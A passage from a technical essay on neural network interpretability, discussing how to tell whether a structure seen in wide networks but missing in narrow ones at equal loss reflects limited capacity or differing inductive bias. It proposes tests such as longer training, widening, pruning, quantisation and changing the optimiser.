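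The same experiment contains an unusually well-matched set of networks. Five shapes, ranging from 20 layers at width 296 to 48 layers at width 192, have losses within about 0.002 of each other. They have the same number of parameters and were trained on the same amount of text, so the usual trade-off between size and tokens doesn't arise. Sun and colleagues scored how strongly each network's output responds to small changes in the input. From widest to narrowest, the scores were 74, 116, 136, 91 and 69. They vary almost twofold at practically equal loss, without a steady trend in width. Some of this variation may be chance, because two of the five shapes had only one run. Depth also changes along with width in this set, so even a steady trend could have been due to either.

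Deep, narrow networks outperform shallower, wider ones of similar size in some experiments but not in others. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) finds that a model with 36 layers is consistently better than a wider one with 9, when both have 1.01 billion parameters excluding embeddings. But in *Sliding Networks* (2026), networks with four blocks had a lower final training loss than deeper ones with about the same number of parameters in all 60 comparisons. Those losses come from training sequences, so they may partly reflect memorisation.

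Some behaviour seems to follow depth more closely than size. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) studies an effect of repeated words that grows with the number of repetitions and then declines. The decline was 0.327 in a SmolLM2 model with 360 million parameters and 32 layers, but only 0.138 in one with 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers. A researcher who attributed this difference to capacity would have to explain why the smaller model showed the larger decline. However, two models can't establish a rule, and these two were not compared at equal loss.

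### Training the small network for longer

When a wide network has a structure that a narrow one lacks at equal loss, the simplest test of whether limited capacity explains the difference is to keep training the narrow one. If the structure appears, the narrow network had enough capacity for it.

*Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) varies both network width and training length. Its networks approximate a function to help a search method find its minimum. On 13 problems with eight variables, networks with 8, 24, 48 and 96 units each solved 6 after 300 training steps. After 900 steps, the three wider networks solved 8, 9 and 9. Training length made more difference than width, so the paper concludes that incomplete convergence had limited the results. An earlier version reported results at 300 steps and a single width, where the lack of training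 would have been easy to miss.

If the structure stays absent, the test is less informative, because the narrow network may lack the capacity for it or may have converged to another solution that more training won't undo. The researcher also needs to train the wide network longer, because its structure may be temporary.

### Widening a network without changing its function

A second test widens a trained network without changing its predictions. One way is the copying described earlier, which duplicates every unit and halves the outgoing weights. Another is to keep the original network as one part of the wider one and leave the new part inactive at first.

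The widened network and the original have the same loss on every text and have trained on the same data, which is not true of any ordinary pair of checkpoints of different sizes. Comparing them before any further training is a strict check on the structure measure, because the widened network has learned nothing new and any change in S comes from the measure's response to width. Further training then shows whether the extra capacity makes a difference.

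Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, used both methods to increase the width of a six-layer language model from 256 to 512. The model had been trained on simple stories. Both wide versions started with almost exactly the original's predictions but then learned at different rates. Over 128 more training steps, with the data in a fixed order and no dropout (randomly switching off units), the version with an inactive part had the lower loss in all three comparisons, by an average of 0.031, 0.005 and 0.004 nats. When Unlu shuffled the data and added dropout, the copied version had the lower loss in all three, by 0.001, 0.007 and 0.008 nats.

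These two versions had the same size, loss, predictions and training data, but then made unequal progress. Most of the differences are small, and Unlu used few runs, but the results show directly that equal loss doesn't determine what a network will learn next.

One likely reason is that two identical copies of a unit receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network keeps behaving like the narrow one. Dropout can separate them by switching off one copy and not the other. Unlu treats this as an interpretation, since the runs with dropout also used a different data order. But a researcher who widens a network by copying and sees no new structure can't conclude that extra width is useless, because the network may not be using it. It's safer to try both methods and check that the copies have diverged.

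A positive result is also ambiguous. If the structure appears in the widened network but not in the original after the same further training, the extra units helped. They may have provided storage, or new starting points for the search, as in sparse parity.

### Cutting a wide network down

A small network may lack the structure because it is too small to hold it at that loss, or because training didn't find it. To test for the second, a researcher can train a wide network until it has the structure, remove units until it is as narrow as the small network, and retrain it briefly. If the pruned network keeps the structure at a loss no higher than the small network's, then a network of that size can have the structure and reach that loss, and ordinary training of the small network didn't find that solution.

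Removing units, or pruning, can also show how full each network is. In the example with 100 features, every dimension of the narrow network holds two features. Removing one dimension raises the loss on each of its features from 0.5 to 1, so the total loss rises by 1. The wide network whose training stopped early has 50 empty dimensions, and removing them doesn't change its loss.

| Units removed | Increase in loss, narrow | Increase in loss, wide |
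|---|---|---|
| 10 dimensions, least useful first | 10 | 0 |
| 10 percent of dimensions, at random | 5 | 5 on average |

Randomly pruning the same percentage of dimensions from each network doesn't show the difference between them, because the wide network loses twice as many dimensions but half of those are empty. Removing the least useful dimensions first does show it. The strongest evidence against a capacity limit would be a narrow network that lacks the structure despite having spare units, since a lack of room could hardly explain the absence.

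Quantisation, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, is a gentler version of the test. Rounding shifts every direction slightly, which should do more damage where many features are packed together. But at equal loss the small network has also trained on more text, and longer training may itself make a network more sensitive to rounding. The comparison is more convincing if the researcher repeats it on checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens.

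### Changing the data or the optimiser

With artificial data, researchers can change how much a network has to store. According to Guo and colleagues, halving the number of active features from 50 to 25 lowers the critical width by about 43 percent. If limited capacity causes the size effect, the same change should shift the effect to networks about 43 percent narrower. This is a stronger test than checking whether simpler data reduces the effect at all, because the prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong.

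Adding irrelevant inputs tests the other explanation, that wide networks are better at finding the relevant inputs. In sparse parity, the extra inputs make the relevant ones harder to find but don't make the answer harder to store. If adding them increases the advantage of wide networks, the advantage probably comes from search.

Changing the optimiser is often the easiest test, since a network's capacity doesn't depend on the training method. If a small network develops the structure with Muon but not with AdamW, it has enough capacity for that structure. Effective rank grows differently with width under these two optimisers, so its growth isn't a direct measure of capacity. Different learning rates, batch sizes and parametrisations are worth trying for the same reason.

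### What each test would show

The table assumes that, at equal loss, the wide network has the structure and the narrow one lacks it. "Inductive bias" includes cases where the narrow network could hold the structure but training rarely produces it.

| Test | If capacity is the limit | If inductive bias differs |
|---|---|---|
| Train the narrow network for longer | Structure stays absent | Structure may appear late or stay absent |
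| Widen the narrow network, then train it further | Structure can appear once the network uses the new units | Structure may stay absent, because training continues from the old solution |
| Cut the wide network down to the narrow width | Structure disappears or the loss rises, whatever the method | Structure and loss can both survive |
| Remove the least useful units from the narrow network | Loss rises almost at once | Some units may be spare |
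| Quantise both networks | Narrow network probably suffers more | No clear prediction |
| Reduce the number of features in the data | Size effect moves to narrower networks by a predictable amount | Size effect may stay where it is |
| Add irrelevant inputs | Little change | Wide network's advantage may grow |
| Swap the optimiser or parametrisation | Structure stays absent from the narrow network | Structure may appear under some settings |

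If one narrow network has the structure at the loss in question, capacity isn't the obstacle, however the researcher produced that network. Repeated failures to produce one make a capacity limit more likely but can't prove it, because another method might succeed. Proving a limit requires theory, which so far can provide a proof only for simple cases, such as the toy model that Scherlis and colleagues solved.

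A researcher could start with Liu and colleagues' networks near the entropy floor and cut a large one down to the size of a small one. If it kept its higher probe accuracy, the larger size would have helped training find the solution but would not be needed to store it.
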